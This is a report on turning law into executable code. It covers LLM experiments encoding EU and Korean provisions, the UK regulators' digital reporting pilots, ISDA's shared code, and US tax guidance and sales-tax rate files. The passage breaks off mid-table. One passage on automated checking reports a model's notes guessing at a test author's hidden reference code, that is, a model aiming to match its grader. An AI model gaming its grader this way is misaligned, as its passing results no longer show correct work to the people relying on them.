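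The Georgetown team and Bae set different tasks, so their scores can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. But the 2024 models struggled to list all the conditions of one benefit programme, while the best of Bae's models wrote working code for a rule spread over four layers of law.

Models can turn the same law into working code and still disagree about what it says. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) gave ten provisions of EU law to nine leading models, each from a different company. Each model turned each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to one legal result, such as "this practice is prohibited". Another model call matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A logic solver then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts on which they gave different results.

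Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Sharing more structure did not make two trees agree more often, and the group of pairs with the most in common had a slightly higher rate of disagreement, 58 per cent, than the other groups. David Graus also found model-written rules that resembled a human version in structure but not in results, in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026).

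The models in the EU experiment saw only the text of each provision, without official guidance or case law, so better-informed models might disagree less. But an agent that reads only a feed of amended legislation would also lack that guidance and case law. Vernie and Grabmair also could not confirm that the matching of conditions was correct.

### One exception, two encodings

The disagreement over Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act shows how a single connecting word can change the result. The article bans systems that sort people by their biometric data, such as face shape, to infer race, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other traits. It exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

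An encoder has to decide whether "lawfully acquired" limits only the first half of the exception or both halves. Four conditions are enough to write down the two readings:

- C: the system sorts individuals by biometric data to infer a listed trait.
- W: the supplier acquired the data lawfully.
- L: the system labels or filters a dataset.
- E: the system categorises biometric data for law enforcement.

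If law enforcement is a separate exception, the code is:

prohibited = C and not ((L and W) or E)

If lawful acquisition is a condition of the whole exception, it becomes:

prohibited = C and not (W and (L or E))

Every other part of the two encodings is identical. They differ only when C and E are true and W is false.

| Facts | Law enforcement as a separate exception | Lawful acquisition always required |
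|---|---|---|
| Police sort lawfully acquired photographs by race | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police sort unlawfully acquired photographs by race | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A company labels lawfully acquired photographs by race | Allowed | Allowed |
| A shop infers the race of passing customers | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Both readings are defensible. The first follows the grammar, because "lawfully acquired" stands next to "datasets" and the words after "or" do not repeat it. The second avoids the odd result that police could use unlawfully acquired data for something a company could do only with lawfully acquired data. A test suite without the second row of facts would pass both versions.

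Vernie and Grabmair found this split among the models. Their example was a company that sells police a system for inferring race from faces and does not use it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The product was illegal under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but legal under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The ninth model's encoding did not contain this choice.

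Claude's encoding reached its result by joining the conditions of the exception with "and", while Gemini's joined them with "or". A plain "and" between the two halves of the exception would be too strict, because it would also ban the company in the third row, which has nothing to do with law enforcement. The second formula above is a more careful version of the strict reading.

People disagree about the clause too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Suppose an agent vets new products for an online marketplace. Whether it lists this product would depend on which encoding the agent's supplier chose, and the marketplace might never learn that other encodings were possible.

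### What a better encoder could fix

Encoders disagree because wording is unclear, cases are missing, or provisions conflict. Skill resolves part of each problem, and research resolves a different part.

Wording can be unclear because its grammar is loose, as in Article 5, or because it uses vague terms such as "undue hardship". A good encoder can look up how courts have interpreted a vague term. Escher and colleagues explain that most US federal appeals circuits use the strict Brunner test, under which debtors must prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Two circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. Software could apply whichever test binds the debtor's local court, but none of the teams did this. Six of the nine computer-science teams asked users whether they faced undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability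 law. Three mixed teams used only the strict test, and two merged it with the lenient one, which no court has done.

Even the right test leaves a judge to decide how the word "minimal" applies. Many of the law students replaced it with the federal poverty line because a computer can compare two numbers. That made the tools harsher than the law, since courts have cancelled the student loans of people above that line. The law sets no number, so greater skill would not have helped the students find the correct one. An encoder can leave the question to a person, as one mixed team did by sending student debtors to a lawyer. Otherwise somebody has to choose a threshold, and only the body that makes the rule has the authority to do so before a dispute reaches court.

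Missing cases are easier to fix when the encoder caused them. The statute in Escher's study covered debtors with several kinds of debt, but the flowcharts left them out. Systematically testing combinations of debts would have revealed the error.

At other times the law itself leaves the case open. Australia's Copyright Act lists three matters to consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, but introduces them with the word "include", so a court may consider others. An encoder who codes only those three excludes matters that the Act allows. Nobody can code the unlisted matters in advance, but an encoder can add a third result, besides yes and no, that refers the case to a person. When a rule does not provide for a case at all, like the household without dependants in New Zealand's draft rates formula, any value the program returns is a new rule. Drafting the text and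 code together gives the legislature a chance to make that rule itself.

Software is better at finding conflicts between provisions than other kinds of disagreement. A solver can list every situation in which one rule requires what another forbids. Turnip lets a coder declare that one rule overrides another, and without that declaration it draws no conclusion from two conflicting rules. If the law ranks the provisions, for instance by making one an exception to the other, a better coder can remove the conflict by recording the ranking.

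Sometimes the law provides no clear ranking. When Korea changed its size tests in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. The main Act separately gives a company that outgrows the limits a three-year grace period. The transitional provision adds that companies it protects shall not count as small or medium enterprises under the grace rule. This could mean that they cannot have both protections at once, in which case the three years begin when the transitional period ends. It could also mean that they never get the grace period. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that addresses this, and the usual methods of interpretation favour the second meaning without settling the question. An encoder has to pick one, and for a company above the new limits the choice affects up to three years of tax,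 procurement and financing benefits.

### When encoders agree

An operator might try to avoid these problems by collecting several encodings and using the result that most of them share. If encoders work independently and are usually right, a mistake by one will stand out against the others. In the EU experiment, comparing Kimi K2.5's encoding with Claude's and GLM-5.1's exposed an error. Under the directive on unfair contract terms, a term is open to challenge if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 wrongly required two conditions for this where either was enough.

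In the same example, Kimi and GLM made the same mistake, so comparing their encodings could not reveal it. Under the directive, a term always counts as not individually negotiated if it was drafted in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. Both models treated drafting in advance as the definition, although a customer may have just as little say over a clause that a gym manager improvises at the desk. Vernie and Grabmair noticed the error only by checking the encodings against the law. People also share mistakes, as when several of Escher's teams independently invented the same escape route for fraudsters.

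Agreement can also mean that there was little to compare. When two models' trees shared less than a fifth of their structure, 97 per cent of pairs gave equivalent results, because few conditions remained on which they could differ. These comparisons tested the least, so an operator that took their high agreement as confirmation would be reassured without good reason.

Two encodings of the same rule may agree for years before they diverge. In Bae's experiment, a model that was given only the current law, without the transitional provision, wrote a function that used the grace period instead. Until the 2017 financial year, this gave protected companies the same status. On Bae's reading of the law, the results then diverge. The function would have passed a test on data from 2015 to 2017, just before it began to fail.

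Automated checking has the same weakness if the checker interprets the law as the encoder does. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) describes a system in which one component turns a regulation into code and another verifies it, in a loop. The code separates whether a rule applies, whether someone complied and what follows, so a person can inspect it more easily. But if both components interpret "lawfully acquired" in the same way, the loop can finish without flagging that another reading exists. Bae also found that one model's working notes included guesses about the test author's hidden reference code. A model that tries to match its grader can succeed without having interpreted the law correctly.

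Even if all these technical problems were solved and every encoder agreed, a court could still read the rule differently, and its reading would prevail. Nor does the consistent practice of the people a rule governs settle its meaning. In the Korean dispute, the companies' own reports fit the stricter reading in 130 company-years and the more generous one in 59. Bae treats this as evidence of how companies applied the provision, not as proof of what it means. The majority is also fragile evidence, because the split was close until Bae corrected errors in the data extracted from the reports.

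Disagreement between encodings is more useful to an operator than agreement, because it shows where someone needs to make a choice. Some pairs of encodings in the EU experiment differed in tens of thousands of ways, but most of these differences were variations on a few disputes. Vernie and Grabmair reduced them to 148 representative cases across the ten provisions and had a model write each up as a short story. A lawyer could read that many before an encoding takes effect. If the code's supplier settles the cases instead, the supplier decides what its customers' agents may do.

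## Bank reporting rules published as code in the United Kingdom

Between 2016 and 2019, two British authorities tested a plan to publish bank reporting rules as programs that banks' systems would fetch and run. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises more than 50,000 financial firms, and the Bank of England, the central bank, which also supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority. The plan, called Digital Regulatory Reporting, used conventional software and test data and involved no language-model agents. It went further than the New South Wales pilot because the regulator's code would have produced firms' reports as well as answering their questions.

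The FCA requires every firm it regulates to send it reports, and it receives more than 500,000 scheduled ones a year. The FCA's *Using technology to achieve smarter regulatory reporting* (2018) explains that each firm builds its own interpretation of the rules into its systems, which makes reports inconsistent. Changing the reports is also slow. In 2016 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gained powers over buy-to-let mortgages, but the existing reports did not show how large these loans were compared with the value of the properties. The Bank spent six months defining a new report with firms and two years rolling it out, and good data arrived only in the second quarter of 2019. The Bank's January 2020 discussion paper, *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector*, calls a lag of two to three years typical.

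Under the plan, firms would describe their data in shared terms, the regulator would publish coded instructions that used those terms, and software would apply the instructions to each firm's data and return the result. The regulator would take over the work of coding the rules, which firms and their vendors had done themselves, and could then change what every firm reported by changing the code.

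The regulators did not decide whether to keep the written rules. Micheler and Whaley (2019), in *Regulatory Technology*, describe the idea as replacing rules in legal language with computer code. The team that ran the pilots allowed for either option, with the regulator publishing the text beside the code or replacing the text with code.

### A rule change that no firm had to read

The idea came from an FCA hackathon in November 2016. A year later, the FCA and the Bank held a two-week event where participants built a working demonstration for one line of one form, on which a firm reports what it owes its retail customers.

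Experts first gathered every passage in the two regulators' rulebooks that affected this line. The rule was too imprecise to convert into code, so FCA and Bank staff wrote a more detailed definition of "retail customer account". The participants encoded the definition and matched its terms by hand to mock-ups of firms' databases. They then created 250,000 customer accounts with balances. The software picked out the accounts that met the definition, added up their balances and filled in the line.

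The participants then changed the rule by altering the thresholds in the definition, and reran the encoding and reporting steps without changing the link to the firm's data. Total liabilities stayed the same, but the share that counted as retail changed. The FCA concluded that a firm's systems could carry out a rule change "without any human interpretation".

That is true only of people at the firm. The regulators' staff interpreted the rule when they wrote the missing definition, and again when they chose new thresholds. The demonstration moved interpretation from the firms to the regulators.

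The FCA's diagram of the new process still showed a review before the firm submitted its report. But the reviewer sees a finished figure and may not know that the rule behind it has changed. In the 2017 test, someone who checked only the total would have seen nothing unusual.

### Two pilots with the banks

The first pilot ran from June to December 2018 with Barclays, Credit Suisse, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander. The team coded two rules. One limits mortgages of more than 4.5 times the borrower's declared income to 15 per cent of the mortgages a lender sells. The other requires a bank to hold top-quality capital worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

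The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes a prototype built on a distributed ledger, a shared record that several computers keep in sync. Each regulator and firm had its own node. Subject experts and engineers wrote the rules in JavaScript and loaded them into the regulator's node, which sent them to the nodes of the firms they applied to. The code ran there on invented data. The firm's data stayed where it was, and the regulator received only the result. Regulators could schedule a report or run one at any time, and they could also pull data directly from a firm's node.

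In this design the regulator made the rule, encoded it, distributed it and decided when to run it, while the bank supplied the data. A bank that wanted to refuse a change would have had to withhold its data or leave the network, since the prototype had no separate step for accepting new code. The team did not consider the prototype ready for real use and had left security, performance and quality assurance out of scope.

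Writing the code was harder than transferring it. Someone had to add assumptions before a computer could follow even the instructions that regulators had meant to be unambiguous. The team began to design a restricted language for officials to write rules in, so that software could generate code from them. It translated small parts of the rulebook this way but ran out of time to test the generated code in the prototype.

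HSBC joined the second pilot, which ran from February to October 2019, bringing the number of firms to seven. This time the team mainly wanted to find out whether the plan was worth paying for, and it also looked for existing products that could run it. It wanted something that worked for firms of every size, used open standards, did not depend on one technology and could grow to cover more reports. It also wanted a lawyer or compliance officer to be able to check that the code matched the written rule.

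The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* found that no product met all these requirements. Publishing rules in a common programming language such as JavaScript would tie everyone to that language. Some products relied on standards that their vendors owned, while some of the open ones covered only part of a regulation or had few tools and users. The market was changing quickly and the finding is seven years old, so it is poor evidence about products on sale in 2026. The requirement that a lawyer should be able to check the code remains a useful test for any rule feed.

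The team had more success with the data. In six weeks it built a model that described ten mortgage reports with 160 definitions instead of 860. Nobody had yet validated the model or used it for a live report.

### What the plan would save

To estimate reporting costs, the team surveyed eleven larger banks and lenders and received usable answers from 126 small and medium-sized firms. It estimated that a large firm spent an average of £450,000 a year running its mortgage reports and another £700,000 on changes to them. These figures include staff but not technology, because firms could not say how much of their computing was for reporting. The highest estimates for changes were about three times the lowest. Mortgage reporting made up only 5 to 10 per cent of total reporting costs at the firms that gave both figures.

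The survey only partly supports the FCA's claim that inconsistent interpretation of the rules is among the biggest cost drivers, along with preparing reports and handling queries. Interpretation accounted for about 15 per cent of the cost of mortgage reporting, compared with 30 per cent for preparing data and 40 per cent for producing the reports. It made up 20 per cent of the money spent on changes and 5 per cent of running costs. Misreading a rule may also add to later costs, such as answering the regulator's questions, but the survey can't show how much because it sorts costs by stage.

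Firms would therefore still have to do much of the work if rules were published as code. The team expected a large firm to save about 65 per cent of its interpretation costs and half of its production costs, while its data preparation costs would rise slightly. Its yearly spending on mortgage reports would fall from £1.14 million to £760,000. But the firm would also have to pay about £361,000 towards a new central body to maintain the standards and run the system, which would reduce the saving to 2 per cent of current spending.

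The team then modelled how long a large firm would take to recover its investment.

| How the plan is introduced | Largest shortfall for the firm | First year in which the firm is ahead | Position after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage reports only | £1.23 million | None within ten years | £457,000 behind |
| Mortgage reports only, reusing existing standards | £427,000 | Year 3 | £3.59 million ahead |
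| Mortgage reports only, plus a rule change that would otherwise cost £3 million | £1.23 million | Year 4 | £661,000 ahead |
| Mortgage reports and two other kinds of report | £5.15 million | Year 7 | £8.65 million ahead |

The team judged the plan's viability to be low for mortgage reporting alone because of the result in the first row. The other rows depend heavily on assumptions. The savings are the team's own estimates, and the two extra kinds of report in the last row are hypothetical. The model also leaves out the regulators' costs of writing and maintaining the code, which the team did not try to estimate.

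The third row is the most relevant to a rule feed. A single expensive rule change turns a ten-year loss into a gain, because the regulator's code would spare each firm most of the work of interpreting the change and rebuilding its reports. Firms would therefore have the strongest financial reason to automate large changes, where a mistake in the code could also do the most damage.

### Straight through, or past a person

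The pilots left open how much people would do once the system was running. Software might fetch the rule, collect the data and send the report in one "straight through process", or firms and regulators might add controls so that people could oversee it. The FCA says both are possible and recommends neither.

A firm could examine new code when it arrives, test it on old data and delay it if the results look wrong, or it could let the code run and check only the finished report. The first pilot's team insisted that firms must be able to verify their data before giving it to regulators, which amounts to the second kind of check. This protects a regulator from bad data, but it gives a firm little help when the rule itself is bad.

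Whether a firm can do the first kind of check also depends on where the code runs. The second pilot's team assumed in its cost estimates that a central body would produce the reports from data the firms supplied. A firm would then have no copy of the code to hold back. According to the FCA's summary, PA Consulting, which the regulators hired to review the project, recommended that firms keep generating their own reports with their own systems, based on open standards. This would cost more because firms would duplicate work, but each firm would have somewhere to test a change before using it.

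In 2020 the Bank of England asked the industry what it wanted and received more than 60 written responses. *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector* (2021), published by the Bank, records a disagreement about what "instructions as code" meant. Some firms wanted code that would run automatically and take people out of much of the work. Others wanted instructions with the precision of code, perhaps in pseudocode, that a person would still translate into software. With pseudocode, the regulator would not need to maintain versions in several programming languages, and someone at each firm or its vendor would have to read every change.

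Many firms wanted to keep interpreting the instructions themselves. They said this was when they checked whether the data requested suited the regulator's purpose. They also objected strongly to the Bank of England pulling data from their systems in real time. Firms have an obvious interest in controlling what the regulator sees, but the Bank also saw value in their work. Firms often understand the full effect of a change only when they build the software to implement it, and their questions then reveal problems in the instructions. The Bank would like those questions earlier, but if it supplied finished code, firms might never ask many of them because they would not have done the work that prompts them.

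### Who answers for wrong code

At present, regulators are responsible for the rules and firms for the data they report. In October 2019, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about their senior managers' duty to ensure that returns are accurate, and said it would commission more outside reviews of large firms' reporting. Holding managers responsible for accuracy is reasonable when their firm chose how to interpret the rule, but harder to justify when the regulator made that choice and sent it to the firm as code.

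A small error in the published code could make a compliant lender appear to breach the mortgage rule from the first pilot. Suppose a lender has sold 1,000 mortgages. In 140 of them the loan is more than 4.5 times the borrower's income, and in another 20 it is exactly 4.5 times. The rule counts only loans above 4.5 times income, so the lender's share is 14 per cent and it complies. If the published code uses "at least 4.5" instead of "more than 4.5", the share becomes 16 per cent and the system reports a breach.

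This lender would probably object, and it could use its own data to prove the error. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the code missed some of the loans above the limit, lenders that broke the rule would appear to comply and would have no reason to complain. The regulator would see only passing results unless it also pulled the underlying data. Since every lender would run the same code, no report would stand out.

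From the start, the FCA listed the liability of regulators and firms among the challenges, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the 2018 consultation. The first pilot's team asked what legal basis the code would have and who would be responsible for errors in converting the rules, but answered neither question. It also warned that some rules depend on a firm's circumstances, so a single interpretation might not suit every firm. The Bank of England then promised to commission a joint review with the FCA of the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code.

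When the Bank published its 2021 plan, some of its own staff still feared that firms would no longer be responsible for the data they provided if the regulator took over interpretation. Firms worried that a manager who approved a small number of figures on a spreadsheet might in future have to approve a whole data model, and some thought the rules on senior managers' responsibilities would need updating.

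Without reliance protection, a firm would need to compare the official code with the official text before using it, which is much of the work the plan was supposed to save.

The legal status of the code also affects how quickly the regulator can fix it. If the code is part of the rule, a firm that follows it is legally protected, but the regulator can correct a mistake only through the formal process for amending a rule, which the FCA describes as potentially long and difficult. The FCA therefore suggests writing the code and the text together, as New Zealand's Better Rules teams did, but any errors that officials missed would stay in force until the amendment was complete. If the code is only guidance, the regulator could correct it the same day, but firms would have less legal protection for following it, and the correction could reach their systems without the consultation that a rule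 change requires.

### From code back to definitions

After the second pilot, the regulators turned to more basic work. In the first half of 2020 they began pursuing their data projects separately, citing different mandates and priorities. PA Consulting had advised them to build a dictionary of precisely defined terms first, and to wait for better tools before choosing how to write executable rules. The FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* describes the third phase as laying the foundations needed "to eventually create" machine-executable rules.

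In its 2021 plan, which it shared with the FCA, the Bank expected reform to take at least ten years. The plan included one small experiment with code, an upgrade to a spreadsheet that the Bank already published. The spreadsheet showed firms how the Bank calculated certain measures of liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to meet payments as they fall due. The Bank saw the upgrade as a way to learn how to deliver instructions as code. Firms can inspect the tool's calculation, but the tool does not take over their reporting. The Bank also joined a project on machine-executable mortgage reporting with the FCA, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a derivatives industry association.

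By March 2024 the two regulators were working on clearer definitions, better data checks and a portal where firms could ask questions. The Bank of England's *Transforming Data Collection* mentions executable instructions only as something the FCA might provide in the long term. JWG, which publishes news on regulatory technology, noted that an update to the FCA's data strategy left the project out, and named high initial costs and a shortage of skills as the main obstacles.

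By then the regulators had other ways to cut costs. The Bank was reviewing all the data it needed from banks and planned to drop reports it did not use, and the FCA was testing a procedure for retiring its own reports. Abolishing a report requires no code and saves a firm the whole cost of producing it.

### Code written by the industry

The derivatives industry has pursued the same goal differently. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) represents participants in the over-the-counter derivatives market, where two parties agree contracts such as interest-rate swaps directly with each other. In ISDA's own Digital Regulatory Reporting, members agree how to interpret a reporting rule, and ISDA distributes that interpretation as code.

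The code relies on the Common Domain Model, a standard way of describing derivatives trades and what happens to them, such as a payment or a change in terms. ISDA tested the model with the British regulators during the second pilot. They used it to code four data points from two derivatives reports and linked the code to test files of trading data from firms. The FCA saw this as a sign that one data model could serve several reports, though four data points are a small sample and few firms had adopted the model at the time.

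Derivatives suit this approach better than mortgages because the market had already standardised much of its data. Firms also have more to gain. Four large firms told the pilot team they spent an average of £3.25 million a year running derivatives reports and £3.85 million on changes, about six times the cost of mortgage reporting. The UK firms surveyed reported to an average of seven jurisdictions. If each regulator published code in its own format, a bank would have to connect seven feeds and resolve the conflicts between them. An international association can instead express all seven sets of rules using the same trade data.

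A rule change goes through more steps under this arrangement. The regulator publishes an amendment as text, and ISDA's members discuss what it requires and agree on a reading before ISDA releases new code. ISDA is not a regulator, so it cannot oblige a bank to load the code, and the bank remains responsible for its reports. People who know the market therefore examine each change before it can affect anyone's software, and each bank can still decline it. However, a bank may rarely use that freedom, because once its competitors have adopted a reading, a bank that departs from it has to explain why its reports look different.

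Firms were comparing interpretations of reporting rules long before anyone put them into code. The Bank of England found that firms often looked to their peers for guidance, including at meetings of trade bodies and software vendors, because they wanted to make the same judgements as the rest of the industry. Many complained that they had no proper forum for this. Shared code makes these informal understandings precise. It also lets a regulator that can read the code see how the industry has interpreted its rule, which is harder when that interpretation is spread across the internal systems of a hundred banks.

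The arrangement also lets the companies that a rule governs decide together what it means. Where two readings are defensible, the members share an interest in the one that requires less reporting or cheaper changes to their systems. This can influence the result even when they act in good faith, because the people in the discussion know in detail what each reading would cost their employers, and nobody there speaks for the public that the rule protects. A regulator may also find it awkward to penalise companies for a reading that most of the market has adopted openly.

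The members do not have equal influence either. In the Bank's consultation, a smaller firm worried that large ones would dominate any process for agreeing common definitions. Smaller firms may have few specialists to send, and some told the Bank they were afraid to ask questions about the rules in case it made them look bad. If they load code shaped by the largest banks, they adopt an interpretation of the rules that may suit a different kind of business.

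When a regulator publishes code for its own rule, it knows what it wanted the data for, and its reading carries more weight than any trade association's. But it doesn't run a trading desk, and it may not know which of a bank's systems holds the figure it is asking for or what that figure leaves out. A bank that spots an error in ISDA's code can raise it with other members and use its own version in the meantime. Doing the same with the regulator's code is harder because the regulator can fine the bank.

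For ordinary amendments, the industry's route therefore looks safer, provided that the regulator reads the code and objects when it disagrees. More people examine a change before it takes effect, and any mistake does not yet have official force. The regulator's code is better suited to rules that firms would prefer to read narrowly, because a committee of those firms is least likely to catch an overly narrow reading. Under either route, a mistake that everyone makes can still go unnoticed, as happened in the experiments when several encoders agreed.

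JWG reports the view that digital rules for derivatives reporting will succeed only if the Bank and the FCA formally adopt them. Adoption would assure firms that the regulators accept the industry's reading of the rules, but it would also make errors harder to correct. A regulator that adopted the code without examining it closely would be giving official backing to a reading chosen by the firms it supervises. For data standards, by contrast, an industry committee makes recommendations and the British regulators decide whether to follow them.

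Austria went further and built a shared system, which the Bank of England studied for its 2020 discussion paper. The Austrian central bank leads joint work with the banks on how to turn their data into reports. A company set up by a group of large commercial banks then runs the calculations and sends the results to the central bank. By 2020 it handled nearly all of the banks' statistical reporting and some supervisory reports. The central bank can object to a self-serving interpretation before it goes into use, and the banks can point out where an instruction does not fit their data. After they agree, the shared company runs the calculation, and a bank that finds a fault has to persuade the others before anything changes.

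## Official tax answers and tax rate files in the United States

The British pilots ended without deciding who would pay if a bank followed official code that was wrong. Two American tax systems, both using conventional software, have opposite rules for similar official errors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, runs an Interactive Tax Assistant on its website, and a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer from it usually still owes the tax. The second system, unlike the first, is a rule feed. Under the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, states publish sales tax rates in files that sellers' software loads, and a seller that charges a wrong rate taken from a state's file usually owes nothing extra.

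### The Interactive Tax Assistant

The Assistant asks users about their circumstances, then answers a question such as whether they can deduct an expense. Cauble (2026) points out that people without tax expertise are unlikely to look up the tax code or Treasury regulations. They are much more likely to read an IRS publication, and they may also phone the helpline or use the Assistant. For them, the law in practice is the interpretation of the IRS staff who wrote the answers.

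Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two law professors, studied automated tools of this kind across the federal government from 2019 to 2023 and report the results in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025). Another chapter of the same book, *Simplexity* (2025), defines their term for what these tools do, which is to explain the law clearly and simply when the government has neither pointed out the underlying complexity nor changed the law to remove it. On the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, they accept that this helps the IRS explain tax law in ways the public is more likely to understand. But it can also produce a plain yes or no answer to an unsettled question.

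*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) uses one of their examples to show how an answer can be more favourable than the law. A recent graduate who has just started work at a large company asks the Assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. The graduate may enrol expecting a tax saving that the IRS later refuses.

An answer that is too strict does harm that is harder to detect, because the user gives up a deduction and the IRS has little reason to examine a return for an unclaimed deduction. A review of Blank and Osofsky's work, published on the law site Jotwell, adds that simplification can treat different types of taxpayers inequitably. Someone who pays an adviser can learn about the exceptions that a simplified answer leaves out.

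The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, appointed the two professors as consultants, and their report for it became an article (Blank and Osofsky 2023). In its own recommendation, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), ACUS accepts that such tools can save staff time and make advice more consistent, but warns that users may rely too much on answers that seem personal. The Assistant asks about the user's situation, so its answer can look like a ruling on their case.

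An answer from the Assistant is not a ruling, and Cauble notes that people misled by informal guidance have limited ability to seek legal relief. The Tax Court reached a similar conclusion about spoken advice in July 2026 in *Matto*, where a couple asked the IRS to cancel interest on a late payment. *Tax Court Ruling* (Berry, 2026) reports that the court found the couple had not proved an error or delay by the IRS, and that what an IRS representative tells a taxpayer is not legally binding. The case concerned a person's advice, so it is only indirect evidence about software, but an agent that prepared tax returns by consulting the Assistant would expose its user to the same risk.

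### From a county's vote to a seller's checkout

American states, counties and cities can each set a sales tax, and the rate an online seller must charge usually depends on where the buyer is. Vertex's *2026 Mid-Year U.S. Sales Tax Rates and Rules Report* (2026) counted 463 rate changes and new rates nationwide in the first half of the year. Vertex has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tax software, but few sellers could keep up with that many changes by hand.

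The agreement grew out of work by 44 states, the District of Columbia, local governments and businesses to make these taxes easier to collect. The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board, which represents the member states, runs it. By August 2026 the agreement had 23 full members, with Tennessee as an associate, according to the board's *Public Notice* (2026).

Each member with local sales taxes must publish a file of rates, a file of boundary changes, and a file that matches zip codes to rates. It may add a more precise file based on street addresses. Members also publish a taxability matrix, a table showing which kinds of product they tax. Sellers can load the free rate and boundary files themselves or hire a certified service provider, a company the board has approved to calculate and file the tax.

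The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board approved the current wording on local rates in amendments on 18 July 2024, according to Deloitte's *Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board Approves SSUTA Changes on Sourcing Digital Goods* (2024). The board kept the older rules on timing. Local rates and boundaries can change only on the first day of a calendar quarter, after sellers have had at least 60 days' notice. Sellers with printed catalogues get 120 days because they cannot correct a rate once the catalogue is in the post.

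For a rate that starts on 1 July, sellers must have notice by 2 May. The board's *Important Dates* sets a deadline of noon on 20 May for the state to upload its new file, and the board puts the file on its website by 1 June. Sellers then have a month to load the file and test it on old orders. The data must include the start date so that software does not apply the new rate early. The North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Sales Tax Boundary Databases* page labels each quarterly file with the date it takes effect and keeps earlier files available for checking old orders.

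Sellers have less protection when a state changes its own rate. Section 304 of the agreement, in the board's 2016 text, requires a state only to make a reasonable effort to give notice and to start the new rate at the beginning of a quarter. A seller that never hears about the change must still collect the new tax. New Jersey's statute, as published by FindLaw, repeats this rule. The main exception is for a new rate that starts fewer than 30 days after enactment. The state must then excuse a seller that keeps charging the old rate, for up to 30 days after enactment.

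### Who pays for a wrong rate

Suppose a county raises its tax by half a percentage point from 1 July, bringing the combined rate to 7.5 per cent, but the state's file still gives 7.0 per cent. Before the state corrects the file, a seller makes $200,000 of taxable sales to buyers in the county. The seller collects $14,000, which is $1,000 less than the $15,000 the law required.

Section 306 of the agreement requires the state to relieve sellers and certified service providers of liability for charging the wrong amount because they relied on incorrect state data. Neither the state nor the county can claim the $1,000 from this seller. In Washington, *RCW 82.32.750 Purchaser liability* also protects buyers from tax, interest and penalties, so the government bears the whole loss. In this example, the county would lose the money, even though the state published the file.

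Without that relief, the seller would owe $1,000, perhaps with interest and a penalty. It could try to recover the money from its customers, but if the average order was $50, it would have to ask 4,000 people for 25 cents each.

The relief covers only some of the ways in which a seller can end up charging 7.0 per cent:

| Why the seller charged 7.0% instead of 7.5% | Who bears the $1,000 |
|---|---|
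| The state's file was wrong, and the seller looked up addresses as required | State or local government |
| The state's file was wrong, and the seller of a download never asked buyers for an address | The seller, if the state chooses to deny relief |
| The state's file was right, but the seller's software still used last quarter's copy | The seller |
| The state raised its own rate with under 30 days' notice, and the seller charged the old rate for no more than 30 days after enactment | State government |

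To look up an address for goods that need delivery, the seller must have the buyer's full street address and five-digit zip code, and must standardize the address with postal software. The seller then looks for a match in the state's address file, if the state has one, then in the nine-digit zip code records, and finally in the five-digit ones.

A seller of downloads doesn't need the buyer's address to deliver them, so the 2024 amendments require the seller to ask for it. The address field must be at least as prominent as the fields for other information needed for the sale, and the seller may not label it optional. If the buyer leaves it blank, the sale can still go through and the seller keeps its protection. A state can instead accept the five-digit zip code from the buyer's payment card, but must then protect sellers that use that zip code.

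States can also withhold relief from a seller that ignores an address-based file. Kansas had such a rule in its 2017 statutes. The agreement lets a state make a temporary exception where using the file would cause a seller undue hardship.

Section 306 sets no deadline for loading a correction that a state posts mid-quarter. Suppose the state corrects a rate on 20 July and the seller's software next checks for files on 1 August. The seller could argue that it was still relying on the state's wrong data, and the state could reply that the right data had been available for 12 days. Washington has clearer rules for its taxability matrix. When the state amends the matrix, Washington law lets sellers rely on the previous version until the first day of a month at least 30 days after the revenue department notifies the board.

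The agreement does not create these protections in state law. Joining it changes no Minnesota law, and the state must act to carry out each condition, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (2024). Rhode Island has copied an older version of Section 306 into its statutes, in *Relief from certain liability*. North Carolina's law, *Liability relief for erroneous information or insufficient notice by Department*, covers late notice as well as wrong data. A provider that serves sellers in all 24 states therefore has to know each state's version. Nebraska's legislature has ratified the agreement, including amendments up to the end of 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Streamlined sales and use tax agreement; ratified; governing board; members* (2026). A new Nebraska rate can reach a checkout without anyone at the seller reading it, but a new rule about who pays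 for a wrong rate would need another vote by the legislature.

### Corrections after release

The board's public log, *Rate and Boundary Files Updates* (2026), lists each quarterly release and the files that states replaced afterwards. For the four quarters from July 2025, it has 44 entries for later updates, eight of them dated on or after the quarter's first day.

| Quarter beginning | Files released | Later updates before the quarter began | Updates on or after the first day |
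|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 9 | 1 |
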